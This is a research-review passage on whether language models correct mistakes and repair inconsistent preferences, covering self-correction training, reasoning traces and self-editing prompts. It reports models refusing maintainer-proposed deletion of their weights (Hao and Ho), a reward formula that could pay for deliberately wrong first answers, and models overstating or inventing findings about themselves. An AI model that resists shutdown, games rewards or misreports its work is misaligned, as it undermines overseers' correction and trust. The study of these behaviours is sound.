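A corrected answer isn't good evidence that a model noticed a fault. Someone who adds up a column of numbers twice and gets a different total the second time may have corrected the first total without finding the error. For most practical purposes this is fine. But the self-repair view is about systems that change *because* they have noticed an inconsistency, and a model can try again without noticing one.

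Models may be able to find more mistakes than they usually do. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models corrected errors in their own output much less often than the same errors in material from someone else. This gap, called a blind spot, was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), it averaged 64.5% for 14 open models, and adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%.

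*Self-Correction Bench* connects the blind spot to training text that contains few examples of people correcting themselves. A finished essay rarely includes a false statement followed by "wait, that's wrong", so a model trained on such text tends to continue without correcting an error. The added word makes a correction a more likely continuation. On this account, the models have some ability to recognize errors but tend not to use it. However, the figures only cover text that already contains an error, so they don't show how often the same word would lead a model to change a right answer to a wrong one.

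Even a small model can sometimes locate a planted error exactly. In *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026), Qwen3-4B looked for the earliest wrong step in arithmetic and simple equations. It named the right step fairly often, but in other cases named a later one.

### Rewarding successful revision

If models don't habitually correct themselves, training might teach them to. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, found this difficult. They asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to solve competition maths problems twice, the second time telling it that its first solution might contain an error, but not whether it did.

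Training a model to imitate wrong solutions followed by right ones mainly taught it to leave its answers unchanged. Reinforcement learning that rewarded a correct second answer also taught the model to repeat its first answer. A model can earn this reward by learning to improve on its first attempt, or by learning to get the problem right immediately and change nothing. Both work equally well on the training problems, and training favoured the second.

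The researchers' solution, which they call SCoRe, has two stages. The first rewards right second answers while holding the first answers close to what the untrained model would have written, so the model can't succeed just by improving its first attempt. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus of

*α* × (score of second answer − score of first answer),

where a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and *α* is a positive number, ideally above 1. The bonus is positive for a fix, negative for a spoiled answer, and zero if nothing changes.

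With *α* = 2, this formula as written gives a total reward of 2 for two right answers but 3 for a wrong answer followed by a right one, so a model might get more reward by deliberately getting the first answer wrong. This doesn't seem to have been a serious problem, since the model's first answers improved.

| Gemini 1.5 Flash | First answers right | Second answers right | Fixed, as a share of all problems | Spoiled, as a share of all problems |
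|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Imitating corrections | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Before SCoRe training, having the model review its own answers lowered accuracy by 11.2 points. After training, it raised accuracy by 4.4 points. Of this 15.6-point difference, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong answers. The 1.2-point gain somewhat understates the model's improvement at fixing errors, because the trained model had fewer wrong answers to fix. It corrected 14.5% of them, up from about 10% before training.

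The results on programming were different. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on one set of programming problems and tested it on another. SCoRe increased the share of problems on which the model corrected a wrong solution from 7.9% to 15.2%, and reduced the share on which it spoiled a correct one from 4.9% to 3.0%. So the training can teach a model to fix mistakes as well as to leave correct solutions alone, and this carries over to new problems of a similar kind.

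In another comparison, the researchers rewarded the model only for single attempts at the maths problems. This raised the accuracy of its first answers to 61.8%, slightly above SCoRe's, but accuracy fell to 59.4% when the model reviewed them.

### What reasoning models do after their first answer

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 often write that they should check something, or go back and try another approach. Many people have taken this as a sign that training on final answers taught the models to correct themselves. To test this, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, collected 3,427 chains of reasoning from each of eight models, including DeepSeek-R1-0528. They marked every place where the model reached a possible final answer and looked at what happened after the first such answer.

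After the models had reached an answer, more than 90% of their later passages of reasoning ended with the same answer. For most models, fewer than 2% of these passages changed a wrong answer to a right one. The models used 16.8% to 47.8% of their tokens on this extra reasoning, which raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. They reconsidered their answers more often on easier problems.

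*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about DeepSeek-R1. When the model checked its work after giving an answer, it turned only five failed attempts into successful ones, and in all five it had changed only the format.

The 2% figure understates how useful the extra reasoning is, because most first answers were already right. In a separate test, Kang and colleagues used a program to stop Qwen3-8B at its first answer, which lowered its average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. By this measure, continuing to reason removed about a fifth of the model's errors. On the easier Math500 problems, it reduced the error rate from 5.6% to 2.6%. These results may overstate the benefit, because the program could sometimes have stopped the model too early.

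The study also does not measure backtracking before the first answer. A model that starts a proof, reaches a contradiction and tries another method may have corrected a serious mistake, but Kang and colleagues would count this as part of its first try. Their results therefore show that these models rarely overturn a finished answer, but not how often they correct mistakes before reaching one.

Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. The accuracy of first answers rose by 7.7 and 4.6 points, while the contribution of reasoning after the first answer rose by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. As in the experiments by Kumar and colleagues, rewarding correct final answers mainly improved first answers.

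Training models to imitate corrections didn't make them better at correcting themselves either. The researchers trained two small models on solutions from Qwen3-8B, varying how many included a corrected mistake. Even when every solution included one, the models were no more likely to replace a wrong answer with a right one. But training on solutions with more reflection of any kind did improve the models' first answers, perhaps because each solution showed several ways to approach the problem.

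### When two answers conflict

Correcting a mistake requires finding a true answer, while reconciling two conflicting answers requires only making them consistent. A model can check whether its answers are consistent without knowing the truth.

Suppose we ask a model 100 questions, each in two wordings. On 70 questions both answers are right, on 10 the model gives the same wrong answer twice, and on 20 one answer is right and the other wrong. Its accuracy is 80%. We then show it the 20 conflicts and ask it to choose one answer for each. Its accuracy rises to 85% if it keeps the right answer in 15 cases, but falls to 75% if it keeps the wrong answer in 15. Either way, it is now consistent on all 100 questions, including the 10 it got wrong both times.

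When two of a model's factual answers conflict, at least one of them must be wrong. This partly solves the problem of finding mistakes, because the model only has to choose between the two, but that choice may be no easier than the original question. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) describes methods for making answers about simple relations in time and space consistent, but reports finding no effective way to ensure that the results also matched reality.

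Huang and colleagues tested multi-agent debate, which comes close to showing a model its own contradictions. Three copies of GPT-3.5 solved each GSM8K problem, then read one another's solutions and answered again. Accuracy was 83.2% after one round of debate and 83.0% after two, compared with 82.5% for a majority vote among three separate answers. Two rounds of debate require nine answers, and a majority vote among nine reached 88.2%, so voting settled the disagreements better than discussion did.

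Taking a vote among a model's repeated answers helps only if the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. Voting also can't repair a stable preference cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, because the model makes the same three choices each time it is asked. Consistency alone doesn't determine which of those choices it should drop.

Irrelevant details can also determine which answer a model keeps. Reitich gave models the same four candidate answers and found that changing only their order changed how often the models replaced right answers with wrong ones and wrong answers with right ones. The FlipFlop results suggest that when a user points out a contradiction between two answers, the model may withdraw whichever one the user sounds doubtful about.

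Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, tested whether three small models could judge between their own responses. The models revised a text several times to make it less toxic, then chose the less toxic of two of their versions. They chose correctly less often than they had succeeded in reducing toxicity. The researchers conclude that a model can improve a response without recognizing which version is better. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because the researchers measured the reduction in toxicity from the first version to the last, but had the models choose between two versions picked at random, which could have been almost equally toxic.

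*Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI* (2025) reports that Microsoft's Copilot answered the same questions differently in different languages, and that recent chatbots can retract earlier answers as inconsistent. It distinguishes correcting an answer from removing the inconsistency, since a model can apologize and change one answer but still give answers that conflict. A model might also defend the difference by saying that a word and its usual translation don't mean quite the same thing.

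A model can also remove a contradiction by withdrawing both claims. The survey *Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a method that generates several texts, looks for contradictions between them and deletes the contradictory content. This reduces false statements but also leaves less information in the output.

These experiments mostly concern facts, toxicity or whole solutions. A more direct test of self-repair would show a model the three choices in one of its own preference cycles, without mentioning that they conflict. Researchers could then record whether it noticed, which choice it gave up, and whether it gave up the same one when they reordered the choices. *AbductionBench* (2026) provides a way to count conflicts within a single chain of reasoning. A step counts as an unresolved contradiction if a later step conflicts with it and the model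 never acknowledges or resolves the conflict.

### A trained habit of self-correction

The SCoRe results support the training-pressure view in one respect. Before this training, Gemini 1.5 Flash became less accurate when it reviewed its maths answers. Rewarding it for solving problems made it better at maths, but didn't make its reviews helpful. After it was trained to imitate corrections, reviewing raised its accuracy, but by only 1.8 points. SCoRe, which rewards improvement between attempts, produced a larger gain of 4.4 points. If self-correction came automatically with greater skill, we wouldn't expect it to need so much engineering.

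A habit that came from training can still lead a model to repair itself, so these results are weaker evidence against self-repair than they might seem. After SCoRe training, the model revises its answers without access to the correct ones, and does so on problems it never saw in training, so the habit extends at least somewhat beyond the training problems.

The habit still falls short of self-repair in two ways. First, the model revised in response to an instruction about a possible error, and the experiment doesn't show that it would look for errors unprompted or care about finding them. Second, the model was rewarded for matching a correct answer. This can make its factual answers more consistent as a by-product, but it gives the model no practice at settling conflicts that have no correct answer.

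Developers could also train models to repair contradictions. *Red Teaming Language Models for Processing Contradictory Dialogues* (2024) provides more than 12,000 dialogues, about half of them containing contradictions, for a task in which a model detects and rewrites conflicting statements. A model that became good at this might apply the same skill to its own preferences. If a model trained only to revise maths preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, it might reconsider each choice and make the same three choices again.

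## What models do when they can change themselves

A correction that a model makes in a conversation lasts only if the model can change something that carries over, such as its system prompt. Several experiments have let models make such changes, and others have asked models which changes to themselves they would accept. Models with the tools to change themselves use them, often many times, but the changes seldom improve their answers detectably in blind comparisons. None of the experiments shows a model making a lasting change because it noticed an inconsistency.

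### Asking a model to give up a cycle

In an early experiment, *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models would remove cycles in their own preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The experiment used Dominion, a card game in which players compete by adding cards to their decks. For each of 50 random sets of six cards, the researchers described a point in the game and asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 which card they would rather have from every possible pair. GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo. When the researchers pointed out a cycle and asked whether to keep or remove it, GPT-4 chose to remove it every time, while GPT-3.5-turbo did not.

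This is closer to self-repair than correcting a wrong answer to a maths problem, because the conflict was among the model's own preferences. But the researchers found the cycle and told the model about it. GPT-4 may simply have learned from its training text that cyclic preferences are a mistake. The experiment also stopped once the model stated its choice. GPT-4 didn't have to say which preferences it would give up, and its weights and instructions stayed the same. The researchers had set it to give its most likely answer each time, so the same questions in a new conversation would almost certainly have produced the same cycle.

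Lucassen and colleagues saw GPT-4's answers as a warning. To plan well, an agent has to "step back" from failing strategies. Like the agent with the month-long project, it might then also step back from its overall purpose, even if its developers didn't want it to. They therefore describe the larger model's preferences as less stable, meaning it was more willing to revise them, even though they contained fewer cycles.

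One experiment tested when GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo would step back from a failing approach. The models were told to solve quadratic equations that can't be factored, and to try factoring first. Their written solutions were interrupted at regular intervals to ask whether it was time to switch to the quadratic formula. GPT-4 became much more likely to say yes shortly before the point where it actually switched, so its judgement roughly matched its behaviour. GPT-3.5-turbo's answers showed no such pattern. The result is preliminary because the experiment compared only two models, both now old, and different wordings of the question gave quite different results.

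### Models that rewrite their own instructions

The six models in Stroganov's experiment could make lasting changes because they had tools to rewrite their own system prompts. In each round, the model read its current prompt and a note from the previous round, then tested a draft of a new prompt on a copy of itself. It could adopt the draft for the next round, reject it and try again, or end the run.

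Each model was run three times under each of three instructions (become better, become happier, or do whatever you like), for a total of 54 runs. Nearly all had a limit of 20 rounds.

| Model | Runs it chose to end | Drafts rejected | Test conversations per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 71.6% | 14.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 68.2% | 18.4 |
| Grok-4 | 67% | 18.1% | 5.0 |
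| GPT-5.1 | 44% | 15.8% | 2.7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 22% | 43.8% | 5.3 |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 3.6% | 2.8 |

The two Claude models ended every run themselves, usually within three rounds. GPT-4o ended only one of its nine runs. Stroganov let one of the other eight continue to see whether it would stop, and it was still going after 101 prompts. The prompt stayed between 200 and 300 words for most of that time, but typically about 30% of its distinct words were new each round. In one round, GPT-4o replaced "Enhanced" with "Unbounded" and "Innovative" with "Pioneering", kept the same eight sections, and described the result as a significant improvement.

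The instructions also affected whether models ended their runs. Models ended 15 of the 18 runs in which they were told they could do whatever they liked, but only 7 of the 18 in which they were told to improve. Grok-4 ended all six of its runs under the other two instructions but none of the three in which it was told to improve. Instead, it kept adding worthy aims to its prompt, such as "health literacy", until it reached a technical limit.

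The Claude models could have stopped either because they had repaired all their faults or because they had failed to find them. Opus typically explained that it had found no clear problems in its tests. But most of the test questions that the Claude models wrote while trying to improve were routine requests for help. These can expose a bad answer, but not a preference cycle, which shows up only when several answers are compared.

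### Whether the new instructions were better

Stroganov then tested whether the changes made under the instruction to improve had helped. He took questions the models had written for their own tests and generated two new answers to each, one with the old prompt and one with the new. The same model picked the better answer without being told which prompt had produced it. It judged each pair twice, once in each order, and a prompt won only if its answer was preferred both times. Gemini was no longer available for this test.

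A model's first prompt replaced an empty one, so the table separates first prompts from later changes:

| Model | First prompt: better / worse / unclear | Later changes: better / worse / unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 / 0 / 1 | 2 / 1 / 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 / 2 / 0 | 0 / 1 / 1 |
| Grok-4 | 0 / 1 / 0 | 4 / 3 / 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 / 2 / 0 | 3 / 6 / 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 / 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 / 19 |

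Opus's first prompts did well. But in 60 comparisons of later changes, the new prompt won 9, the old prompt won 11, and 40 had no clear winner. GPT-5.1 often made itself worse, because its prompts grew longer and led to wordier, less concrete answers. The models seem to have been poor judges of their own progress. In 631 notes explaining their decisions, they never considered that one good test conversation might have been luck.

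In all 20 comparisons, GPT-4o changed its verdict when the order of the two answers was swapped. A judge that picked at random would do so only about half the time. GPT-4o was apparently choosing by position, as it did when Mazeika and colleagues offered it $3,000 or a car. This may be harmless if the two answers were equally good, but GPT-4o may also have been too biased to detect a real difference. In that case, we can't tell whether the changes it made had any effect.

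This accident is also the closest the study comes to measuring an inconsistency after self-modification. GPT-4o judged each pair of prompts while using the older one, and some of those older prompts came from late in the 101-prompt run. After dozens of rewrites, its verdicts still depended on the order of the pair.

The rest of the study measures what the prompts contain. In 22 of the 54 runs, a model stopped using words for at least one of four central values (honesty, helpfulness, safety and admitting uncertainty) after using them earlier. A model's final prompts resembled its own answers to plain questions about its values more than they resembled other models' answers. This suggests that the models mostly wrote down values they would have stated anyway.

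The text of a prompt is weak evidence of coherence. In one run, Sonnet cut its prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." The first phrase ranks truth above performance, and an agent might reach that kind of decision by reflecting on a conflict between its goals. But a shorter prompt also has less room for contradictions, and the study doesn't show that Sonnet put truth first more reliably afterwards.

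The models Stroganov tested could change only their prompts. The model Fan and colleagues studied could change its weights, but it was fixing failures on tasks, not looking for contradictions. Stroganov ran each combination of model and instruction only three times, so the exact percentages could easily change in a repeat, but the contrast between the Claude models and GPT-4o is probably too large to be chance.

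### Coding agents that edit their values

Self-modification can also make differently instructed agents more alike. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) had Claude Opus 5 improve a program over 15 sessions of up to half an hour each. In one task, from a programming contest, the program had to draw a polygon that scored as many points as possible. The agent began every session by reading an instruction file that included a short statement of values. For example, the "openness" statement favoured bold changes, and the "conservation" statement favoured proven methods. Other agents got values about personal success or concern for others, an irrelevant text of similar length, or a sentence stating that they had no values.

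In the main experiment, software restored the original statement before each session. In a follow-up on the polygon task, the agents could edit their values and keep the changes. The table gives the average final score over ten runs.

| Starting values | Values fixed | Values editable |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 571,927 | 557,242 |
| Concern for others | 559,474 | 548,128 |
| None | 550,220 | 552,375 |
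| Irrelevant text | 549,616 | 542,313 |
| Personal success | 546,739 | 540,794 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 |

The gap between the best and worst group averages shrank from about 60,000 points with fixed values to about 20,000 when the agents could edit their values. The original gap wasn't due to chance, since every openness run with fixed values had outscored every conservation run. With editing, the average of the six groups fell slightly, from about 548,000 to 546,000.

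A supporter of the self-repair view might see this as agents resolving a conflict. An agent with the conservation values had to prefer proven methods and also raise its score. If it found that caution was holding its score back, it could have edited the values to remove the conflict. The conservation agents did improve when they could edit their values, which fits this explanation.

The openness agents don't fit that explanation as well. Their original values had served them best, yet their scores fell when they could edit those values. A simpler explanation for both groups is that all the agents were copies of Claude Opus 5 working on the same problem, so any edits would tend to move their values towards what the model would have written in the first place. The openness and conservation agents both ended up closer to the agents that started with no values. In a preliminary reading, Liang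 and colleagues found that most of the revised statements had become highly specific to the task and had often grown to several times their original length. This also looks more like the agents were accumulating advice about the task than reconciling their values.

The scores compare agents with one another, so they can't show whether each agent's own choices are coherent. Two agents could get identical scores even if each followed contradictory values. It would help to know why the agents made their edits and whether the revised statements contained fewer conflicts than the originals.

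### Which changes a model resists

Whether a model would accept a repair may depend on what it regards as itself. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, trained five open models to give different answers about what "I" refers to. One version of each model learned that it was its weights, another that it was the running process, and others that they were the model family, their goal or their preferences. Each version trained on 1,200 short exchanges. Hao and Ho removed any expression of a wish, an intention or a value judgement, so the exchanges never suggested that the model should protect itself.

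They then described a maintainer who proposed to end one of these five things and leave the others alone. Every version became more likely to refuse when the proposal would end what it had learned to identify with. On average, the refusal rate for these proposals rose by 45 percentage points for the versions that identified with their weights, 52 for the running process, 27 for the family, 24 for preferences and 8 for the goal. When the proposal would end something else, refusals fell in 14 of 20 cases, so the versions did not become more protective in general.

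The versions also applied their descriptions to new situations. Those that identified with their weights usually objected to having those weights deleted. But they approved the shutdown 74% of the time when an identical copy would take over the work, compared with 18% when an unrelated model would. This difference makes sense if they also identified with the copy.

This looks like coherence extending from a model's self-description to its choices, without any training on the choices. But the self-description doesn't logically imply resistance to deletion. A model can identify with its weights, understand that deleting them would end it, and approve the deletion without contradicting itself. Refusal requires the further assumption that the model should continue to exist. The models may have learned this assumption from human writing, where people usually want to go on existing.

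The versions trained to identify with their preferences, whatever those happened to be, matter most for self-repair. If such a model's preferences include a cycle, it regards the cycle as part of itself and might refuse an offer to remove it. A coherent model would defend its preferences in the same way, so resistance to change can preserve an inconsistency as easily as a consistent ranking.

The maintainer in this experiment proposed to replace all of the model's preferences, and a model that objected to that might still welcome a small correction. The models also only chose between written options, so the experiment doesn't show what they would do with control over their own settings. In a further experiment, Hao and Ho gave the trained models control over a successor, and the models tended to build it as a continuation of themselves. A model that did this without first examining its preferences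 could pass on their contradictions.

### Choosing a coherent identity

Other researchers have let models choose among descriptions of what they are. *The Artificial Self* (Douglas et al., 2026) argues that an AI could coherently identify with a single running instance, the underlying model, or the character it plays, and reports that models generally prefer coherent identities to incoherent ones. *Models differ in identity propensities* explains the method. The experimenters wrote identities that were coherent and set a natural boundary for the self, and others that lacked one or both of these qualities. They kept the length, style and emotional richness roughly the same so that models wouldn't simply choose the best-written text. The models preferred the identities with both qualities.

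This is some evidence that models tend towards coherence. But a model that rates identities someone else wrote isn't repairing a contradiction of its own. It may also have learned that contradictions are a sign of bad writing, whatever the text is about.

A harder test is whether a model will give up an incoherent identity for a coherent one. *Incoherent AI identities can also be stable*, a LessWrong post, tests this by extending an experiment from *The Artificial Self*. A system prompt gave the model a self-contradictory identity, and the model rated possible switches to other identities. Some models consistently preferred to keep the identity they had, even when they could switch to a coherent one. The post suggests that this is unsurprising in older models, which often miss the contradictions. The preference was weaker but still present in GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

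This resembles the puzzle about the agent with two prices for a concert ticket, whose own valuations could justify refusing a repair. A less interesting explanation is that developers train models to follow their system prompts, so a model told what it is may keep to that description because of this training. In that case, the result shows that training to follow instructions can outweigh a preference for coherence, at least when the instructions are incoherent.

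*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) cites the finding about coherent identities as one reason to expect models to become more coherent. It also points out that developers increasingly train models to behave the same way when only an irrelevant detail of the prompt changes, so this growth in coherence might owe little to the models' own preferences. The paper notes that current models' personas still drift over long conversations, so a model could choose a coherent identity and then fail to keep it.

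### Whether any model repaired itself

Two episodes in Stroganov's study come closest to a model noticing a fault in itself. In one, from a happiness run with Claude Opus 4.5, the copy under test complained that its prompt used the word "sycophancy" several times. Another copy, which was running the test, pointed out that the word didn't appear, and the first copy admitted that it had made the criticism up. The correction didn't lead to a lasting change, because the run ended without another new prompt.

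In the other episode, Gemini-3 Pro made lasting changes in response to faults it saw in itself. During a happiness run, it gave itself a series of characters, each criticizing the one before. The Gardener had too much to manage, so the model became the Resonance. That was too heavy, so it became the Prism. Two rounds later it was the Weaver, whose tapestry was beautiful but dead and could not grow, so it became the Gardener again.

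If Gemini made each change because it preferred the new character to the old one, its preferences form a cycle, and it went all the way round, like the pizza diner. The comparison isn't exact, because the wording of the prompts changed almost completely each round and the second Gardener may have differed from the first. Gemini also saw only the current prompt and the previous round's note, so it may not have known that it had been the Gardener before. Still, its self-criticism led to repeated changes without making its character any more stable.

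The table shows what each line of work establishes:

| Work | Did anything last? | Did coherence increase? | Was a noticed inconsistency the reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucassen and colleagues | No, the model only stated a choice | Not tested after the choice | The researchers pointed out the cycle |
| Stroganov | Yes, new system prompts | Not measured | No case reported |
| Liang and colleagues | Yes, new value statements | Not measured, though scores converged | Not shown |
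| Hao and Ho | Yes, but the researchers changed the weights | Answers about copies came to fit the trained description | No |
| *The Artificial Self* | No, the models rated descriptions | Models preferred coherent descriptions | Not shown |

These results are weak evidence against self-repair, because no experiment gave a model everything it would need to repair itself. GPT-4 saw its preference cycles but had no way to change itself, while Stroganov's models could change themselves but were neither shown their contradictions nor asked to look for any.

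## Observations that would tell the explanations apart

A decisive experiment would show a model its own contradictions, let it make lasting changes to itself, and compare it with versions of the same model that were trained differently. Several researchers have already run parts of this experiment.

The table shows the expected results of six tests if self-repair, a consistency penalty or by-product consistency is the only explanation. The last column covers the possibility that there is no general trend, only quirks of particular models or questions.

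| Test | Self-repair | Consistency penalty | By-product consistency | No general trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices with no right answer and no penalty | Fewer cycles once the model can review and change itself | No change | No change | Fewer cycles in some models, more in others |
| One base model trained with several penalty strengths | Copies with no penalty also improve if they can edit themselves | Stronger penalties mean fewer cycles, but only on similar questions | Strength makes no difference if accuracy is equal | Effects differ from one base model to the next |
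| Training stage at which consistency appears | Whenever the model can first act on its own contradictions | The stage with the penalty | Gradually, as accuracy rises | A different stage in each model family |
| Offer of a lasting edit | The model finds a contradiction and removes it | It edits something else | It corrects factual errors only | No stable pattern |
| Repair that costs tokens or reward | The model pays if the contradiction costs it more | It doesn't pay | It pays only to get an answer right | Price has no stable effect |
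| New questions after the reflection text is gone | The gain remains | The gain remains only on questions like the penalized ones | The gain remains only where accuracy rose | The gain may stay or vanish |

### Where and when consistency appears

To test choices with no right answer, a researcher could write 1,200 short descriptions of paintings and divide them into 400 groups of three. For each pair within a group, the model would choose which painting a town library should hang, ten times in each order and always in a new conversation. That makes 24,000 answers, far fewer than the 420,000 that Ajayi and colleagues collected from each model. The model's training record would also need to be public so that the researcher could check that nobody penalized inconsistent choices about art.

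A model with no preference among three paintings will often produce a cycle by chance. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) allows for this. One rule it tests is weak stochastic transitivity: if a model chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it must choose A over C at least half the time. A Bayes factor then measures how well this rule predicts the model's answers, compared with a hypothesis that allows any pattern.

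The same model should also answer questions that do have right answers. If consistency is a by-product of accuracy, it should appear only on those questions. But accuracy on one version of a question isn't enough to predict consistency across versions. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini got 98.9% of the original logic questions right, but was consistent across all equivalent versions of a question only 60.3% of the time. A fair test of the by-product explanation therefore has to measure accuracy on every version.

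To test the effect of penalty strength, a developer would train several copies of one model with the consistency term described by Pres and colleagues, changing only its weight *λ*, for example to 0, 0.1, 1 and 10. *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* (2026) reports something similar to a two-point version of this test. It compares Llama-3.1-8B trained with ordinary reinforcement learning to the same model trained with LoGIST, a method that uses the logical structure of the questions. Both versions trained on only one family of logical forms, statements of implication. When the researchers rewrote questions using double negation, the ordinary version changed its answer 32.5% of the time and the LoGIST version 20.1%. When they changed "not both A and B" to "not A or not B", the rates were 34.7% and 22.4%.

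The gain extended to question forms left out of the training. But these were all logic questions with right answers, so the result can't show whether the model would also make more consistent choices about paintings.

Researchers can look for the stage at which consistency appears by testing the versions of a model that its developer saved during training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) does this for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, in three open model families (OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3). A similar study could measure preference cycles after each stage.

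Each stage starts from the model that the previous one produced, so a late improvement may depend on earlier training. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) deals with this by training models along five paths, all of which begin with imitation. One path stops there. Two add a single further stage, which is training on preferred and rejected answers in one and reinforcement learning in the other. The last two add both, in opposite orders. The researchers usually balanced the data in the earlier stages, so that most models reached the last stage without a strong preference for either side. If cycles fell on every path that included a penalty, regardless of order, the penalty explanation would gain support. If they fell on all five paths as accuracy rose, the by-product explanation would look more likely.

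### What a model does with a chance to change

Economists have run a version of the repair test on people. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first asked participants which rules they wanted to govern their choices between lotteries. One rule was transitivity, so a participant who accepted it and chose A over B and B over C would automatically get A over C. About 85% of participants accepted rules of this kind. Participants then made choices that often broke the rules they had accepted. The researchers showed them these conflicts and let them change their choices, give up the rule or leave the conflict alone.

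Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases, gave up the rule in 13%, and left just over a third of the conflicts as they were. The results also varied by rule. According to the appendix, participants repaired 27 of 41 violations of transitivity but only 33 of 96 violations of independence, the rule about mixing two options with the same third one. A model that left some of its cycles in place would therefore not behave very differently from people, so the self-repair view shouldn't have to predict a cycle rate of zero.

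Researchers could give a language model a record of 200 of its own choices, with a few cycles scattered among them, and a notes file that it will read at the start of every later conversation. They should not mention contradictions. They would record whether the model pointed out a cycle, whether its notes resolved it, and whether the cycle was gone from new conversations. Some copies of the model should get records with no cycles. If the model writes "be consistent" regardless of which kind of record it gets, it probably hasn't found the cycles.

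Nielsen and Rehbeck also measured whether people would pay for the chance to repair their choices. Participants ranked the rules they had accepted against a dollar, and 46% would give up the dollar to reconsider choices under at least one rule. A model has no money, but an experimenter can give it a fixed number of tokens for a scored task and deduct 500 if it opens the notes file. Zhou and Ackerman found that models worked no harder for outcomes they preferred, so a promised reward may not motivate them. Losing tokens they need for the task might be a more realistic substitute for the dollar.

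The experimenter should vary both the price and the number of future choices the contradiction will affect. A model that repairs itself to avoid losses should pay more often when a cycle will make it lose points 500 times than when it will lose points only twice. If it pays equally often in both cases, it may just be opening every file it sees.

The last test removes the text in which the model reflected, because a gain could otherwise come from the model following its own written instructions, which disappear with the file. Light, Cui and colleagues tested whether reflection can have an effect without the text in *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026). They had Qwen3.5-4B attempt programming tasks, look at the feedback, and explain what had gone right or wrong. They then trained the model to predict these explanations, without training it directly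 on its actions.

After this training, the model solved 49.2% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified without explanations in its context, up from 44.2%. The problems were not part of the training. So a model's reflections can improve its weights if someone trains it on them. Light and colleagues measured programming success, not consistency, and they chose the training procedure themselves. A researcher could adapt their method by having a model write about its own preference cycles, training it on what it wrote, deleting the text, and testing it on new paintings.

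### Crossing a penalty with self-editing

A single experiment could combine several of these tests. It would train copies of one model to say which of two rivers is longer, rewarding correct answers. Half the copies would also get a penalty whenever their choices among three rivers formed a cycle. No copy would get any training on paintings.

Each copy would then read a record of its own choices about rivers and paintings and write up to 300 words of notes for its future conversations. For half of the copies in each group, the software would load these notes into every later conversation. For the other half, it would load notes of the same length about something else, such as how to lay out a table. In this sham edit, the copies would go through the same session, but what they wrote would have no effect.

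Finally, every copy would choose among new rivers and new paintings, so it couldn't do well just by listing its old answers in the notes. Scoring the groups in the record separately would show whether a model had repaired only the cycles it saw.

All the numbers in the next table are invented. They show the percentage of groups of three that form a cycle, first for rivers and then for paintings. Before the experiment, the rate is 12% for both.

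| Explanation | No penalty, sham edit | No penalty, real edit | Penalty, sham edit | Penalty, real edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-repair | 12 / 12 | 4 / 4 | 3 / 12 | 2 / 4 |
| Consistency penalty | 12 / 12 | 12 / 12 | 3 / 12 | 3 / 12 |
| By-product consistency | 4 / 12 | 4 / 12 | 4 / 12 | 4 / 12 |
| No general trend | 8–16 / 8–16 | 8–16 / 8–16 | 2–8 / 8–16 | 2–8 / 8–16 |

Earlier experiments leave little doubt that penalties work on the questions they cover, so self-repair and the consistency penalty both predict fewer cycles among the penalized rivers. The most useful comparison is therefore between real and sham edits on paintings. With 400 groups of paintings, the standard error of the difference between rates of 12% and 4% is about 1.9 percentage points, so random variation in which questions were sampled would rarely produce a gap of 8 points. Random variation in training could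 still produce one, so the researchers should repeat the whole experiment with several training runs.

Each explanation has a result that would count heavily against it:

- Self-repair fails for this model if real and sham edits leave the same rate of cycles, even though the record contained cycles and the notes could have removed them.
- The consistency penalty fails as a complete explanation if unpenalized copies also improve, on either rivers or paintings.
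- By-product consistency fails as a complete explanation if cycles among paintings fall. It also fails if the penalized copies have fewer cycles among rivers than the unpenalized ones do, at equal accuracy.
- The claim that there is no general trend fails if the same pattern appears in many unrelated base models. If real edits were equally likely to raise or lower the cycle rate, they would lower it in all of five models only about 3% of the time.

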